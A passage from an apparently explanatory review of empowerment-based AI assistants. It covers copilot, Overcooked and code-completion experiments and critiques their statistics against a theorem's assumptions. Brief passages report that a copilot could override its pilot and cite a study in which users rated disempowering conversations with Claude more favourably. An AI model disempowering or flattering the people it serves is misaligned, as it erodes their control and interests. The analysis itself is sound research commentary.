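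Twenty people each flew 50 times with a copilot trained with the empowerment bonus and 50 times with one trained without it. On average, they landed 33% of their flights with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). They agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). They also rated their control higher with the bonus, but the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

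This is good evidence that such a bonus can help real people, but weaker evidence that an assistant doesn't need information about rewards, because both copilots also learned from whether the craft landed at the right site. Every pilot wanted to land, and a steadier craft makes that easier. The copilot could override the pilot, so its help could remove outcomes as well as add them.

### Harder grids and shared kitchens

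*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced random simulations with a learned estimate of effective empowerment. The software learns to make two predictions of future states, one that uses the person's current action and one that doesn't. The difference between them shows how much the action matters, and the assistant learns to make it large.

Myers and colleagues tested the method on grids with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, it learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but eventually matched it. With more blocks, it did significantly better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Both methods aim to give the person more influence, so the result depends heavily on how an assistant estimates that influence.

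They also used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program that had learned to imitate human players took the person's role. The scores for four kinds of assistant were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Method of Du and colleagues | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
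| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

The empowerment assistant beat the random one by 21%, 40% and 32% in the three kitchens. Its lead over reward inference is weaker evidence for the method, because the version of reward inference tested hardly beat random actions in one kitchen and did worse than them in the other two. The comparison also included neither an assistant that stands still nor one given the true score, so it doesn't show how much of the possible improvement the method achieved.

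In one kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until its partner put an onion in an empty pot. It then added another onion to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full and closer to ready.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that no real people took part. The imitation program makes human-like mistakes, but nothing ensures that it meets their theorem's requirements that it follow the Boltzmann rule and can predict how the assistant will behave. Its only goal was also a high score in the game, rather than rewards spread evenly over all states.

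### Programmers

Ellis and colleagues estimated empowerment from text. A language model reads the code a programmer has written so far and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that the programmer wrote next. The method multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest stretch of code for which

−log₂(product of the probabilities) < η

The assistant then learns to suggest stretches like this and stop. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The left side is 0.27 after four tokens and 2.0 after five. The assistant therefore learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer when η = 0.32, and to write all five when η = 4.

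The justification is that an action's mutual information with the future can't exceed the entropy of the action. Predictable code therefore gives the programmer little influence, and the assistant may as well write it. But unpredictable code doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence. For example, a choice between two equally good variable names is hard to predict but doesn't affect what the program does. The method also uses γ = 0, so it never estimates how much influence the programmer's later decisions will have.

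In the simulated tests, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Ellis and colleagues report that their assistant raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. Only one comparison in their tables shows a rise of about that size. With one assistant model and one simulated programmer, the success rate was 9.7% for a baseline trained to copy the programmer's next 20 tokens and 28.2% for their assistant. Averaged over all three assistant models, the rise over this baseline is 98% with one simulated programmer and 117% with the other.

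The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In the comparison that matches the 192%, the same assistant model without fine-tuning reached 17.0%, so fine-tuning it to copy the next 20 tokens had made it worse. Against the best alternative for each model, the gains range from 10% to 151%. The smallest, from 19.8% to 21.8%, is about one standard error. Still, the empowerment method had the highest success rate in all six combinations of assistant and programmer.

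The programmer can reject any suggestion and still write its own code in the same round, so a suggestion adds a possible outcome without removing any. A programmer that always chose perfectly and could check code without effort would lose nothing from any of these assistants, however they were trained. An assistant can do harm here only if the programmer accepts bad code or spends effort reading suggestions, and the empowerment estimate measures neither.

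Ellis and colleagues then tested the method on 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The other was the empowerment assistant with η = 4, a setting that people in a pilot study tended to prefer. At that setting, it had learned from stretches of code with a joint probability as low as 6%, whereas the threshold in the simulated tests was at least 80%.

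| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The reported p-value for enjoyment, 0.015, matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives 0.031, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who prefer the empowerment assistant runs from about 52% to 94%. The difference in relevance was not significant (p = 0.24). For acceptance, the reported p-value of 0.0002 roughly matches a one-sided test that treats the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. Because they came from only 18 people, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

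People accepted a larger share of the empowerment assistant's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21. Its suggestions were also about half as long, which alone could explain why people deleted fewer characters from each one.

The published results of this study measure preference and use, but don't include how many people solved their problem or how quickly. The programmers may well have been right about which assistant helped them more, but these results can't confirm it, because preference and use can differ from reward. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the AI model Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

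### Which premises the experiments met

The theorem of Myers and colleagues is the only published guarantee about effective empowerment and average reward. None of the assistance experiments matched its assumptions:

| Setting | How the person chose | What the person wanted | Horizon of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem | Boltzmann-rational, β fixed | Rewards spread evenly over all states | γ close to 1 |
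| Trapped walker | Always towards the goal | One random square | A fixed number of steps |
| Spacecraft | Real people and simulated pilots | To land at one site | The length of a simulated flight |
| Kitchens | Imitation of human players | A high score | γ = 0.9 |
| Programming | A language model, then real people | A program that passes its tests | γ = 0 |

A higher score isn't enough to test a lower bound. That requires effective empowerment, β and reward on the theorem's scale, and none of these experiments reported all three.

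The experiments show that the proxies can help when people's goals need the controls that an assistant frees. A trapped walker needs an exit, a pilot needs a steady craft, and most programs need some routine code. Too large a bonus made the copilot hover when the goal was to land, which required giving up control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their counterexample with the useless switches applies to assistants like those of Myers and colleagues wherever a person can control more things than they are likely to want. None of these experiments made an assistant choose between freeing useful controls and adding useless ones.

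### Studies that recorded influence and reward together

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, compared a measure of information with real people's results. Their data covered 540,000 examples of people who used keyboards or eye trackers to type, control simulated robots and play video games. They scored each interface by the mutual information between a user's command and the change of state that followed. This equals the sum of two quantities:

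I(command; current state) + I(command; next state | current state)

The score's first term rewards consistent responses to each situation, and its second measures influence over one step. Reddy and colleagues added the first so that scrambled keys would lower the score. The rank correlation between the total score and success at the task averaged 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In each of the five domains, the interface with the highest score also had the highest reward. These results are encouraging for the total score, but they don't show how well influence alone predicts success.

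Song and colleagues measured the effective empowerment of software agents in text versions of a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves disks between rods. They drew the goals at random from the grid's free squares or from all 81 arrangements of four disks, so the possible goals in each puzzle were about equally likely. When they made the puzzles harder, the agents' effective empowerment fell relative to its theoretical maximum, and average reward fell with it.

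The correlation may have a common cause. A more capable agent can both influence more and succeed more often, without either causing the other. An assistant needs to know what happens to reward when it changes the situation while the person's ability stays the same. (The simulation of random environments by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did compare situations for a fixed kind of person, but only for a person who never makes mistakes.)

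### How to test the link directly

A direct test would vary the reward distribution, the noise in people's choices and the horizon separately, and measure empowerment and reward each time. An experimenter can set each participant's reward by paying them for a particular lamp, without telling the assistant which one. The experimenter can make choices noisier with time pressure or unclear labels, then estimate β from those choices. The experimenter can set the horizon by ending the session with probability 1 − γ after each round.

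Suppose an assistant can leave a panel with a red and a green lamp in place, or replace it with one that has four lamps, including those two. The replacement takes three rounds, during which nothing works. The assistant always uses γ = 0.99. A participant gets 1 in every round in which their lamp lights. At the start, the four lamps are equally common as wishes, β is 5 and the participant's γ is also 0.99. Each later row changes one of these conditions. Both measures are discounted averages per round, and effective empowerment is calculated across all participants:

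| Condition | Effective empowerment in bits, small → large panel | Average reward, small → large panel |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 1.00 → 1.94 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Half want red and half want green | 1.00 → 1.07 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| β = 0 | 1.00 → 1.94 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Participant's γ = 0.7 | 1.00 → 1.94 | 0.50 → 0.34 |

Effective empowerment rises in every row, but reward rises only in the first. Averaging over all four conditions would show that the larger panel helps and hide the fact that each of the three changes reverses the result. Real participants may also behave differently than predicted. For example, if people who want red or green ignore the other two lamps, they lose only the three rounds of installation.

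The test should include an assistant that does nothing and one that knows each participant's reward, to show how much help was possible. Unlike the spacecraft copilots, the empowerment assistants should not learn from the participants' scores. Another condition could add switches that nobody wants.

Testing the theorem itself on people is much harder, because people who meet its assumptions choose almost at random. In the two-room world, such a person picks the better room at most 50.25% of the time. An experimenter would need more than 300,000 choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that person from someone tossing a coin, at the usual 5% significance level. Simulated people suit this part of the test better, because the experimenter can set β exactly and calculate both sides of the inequality.
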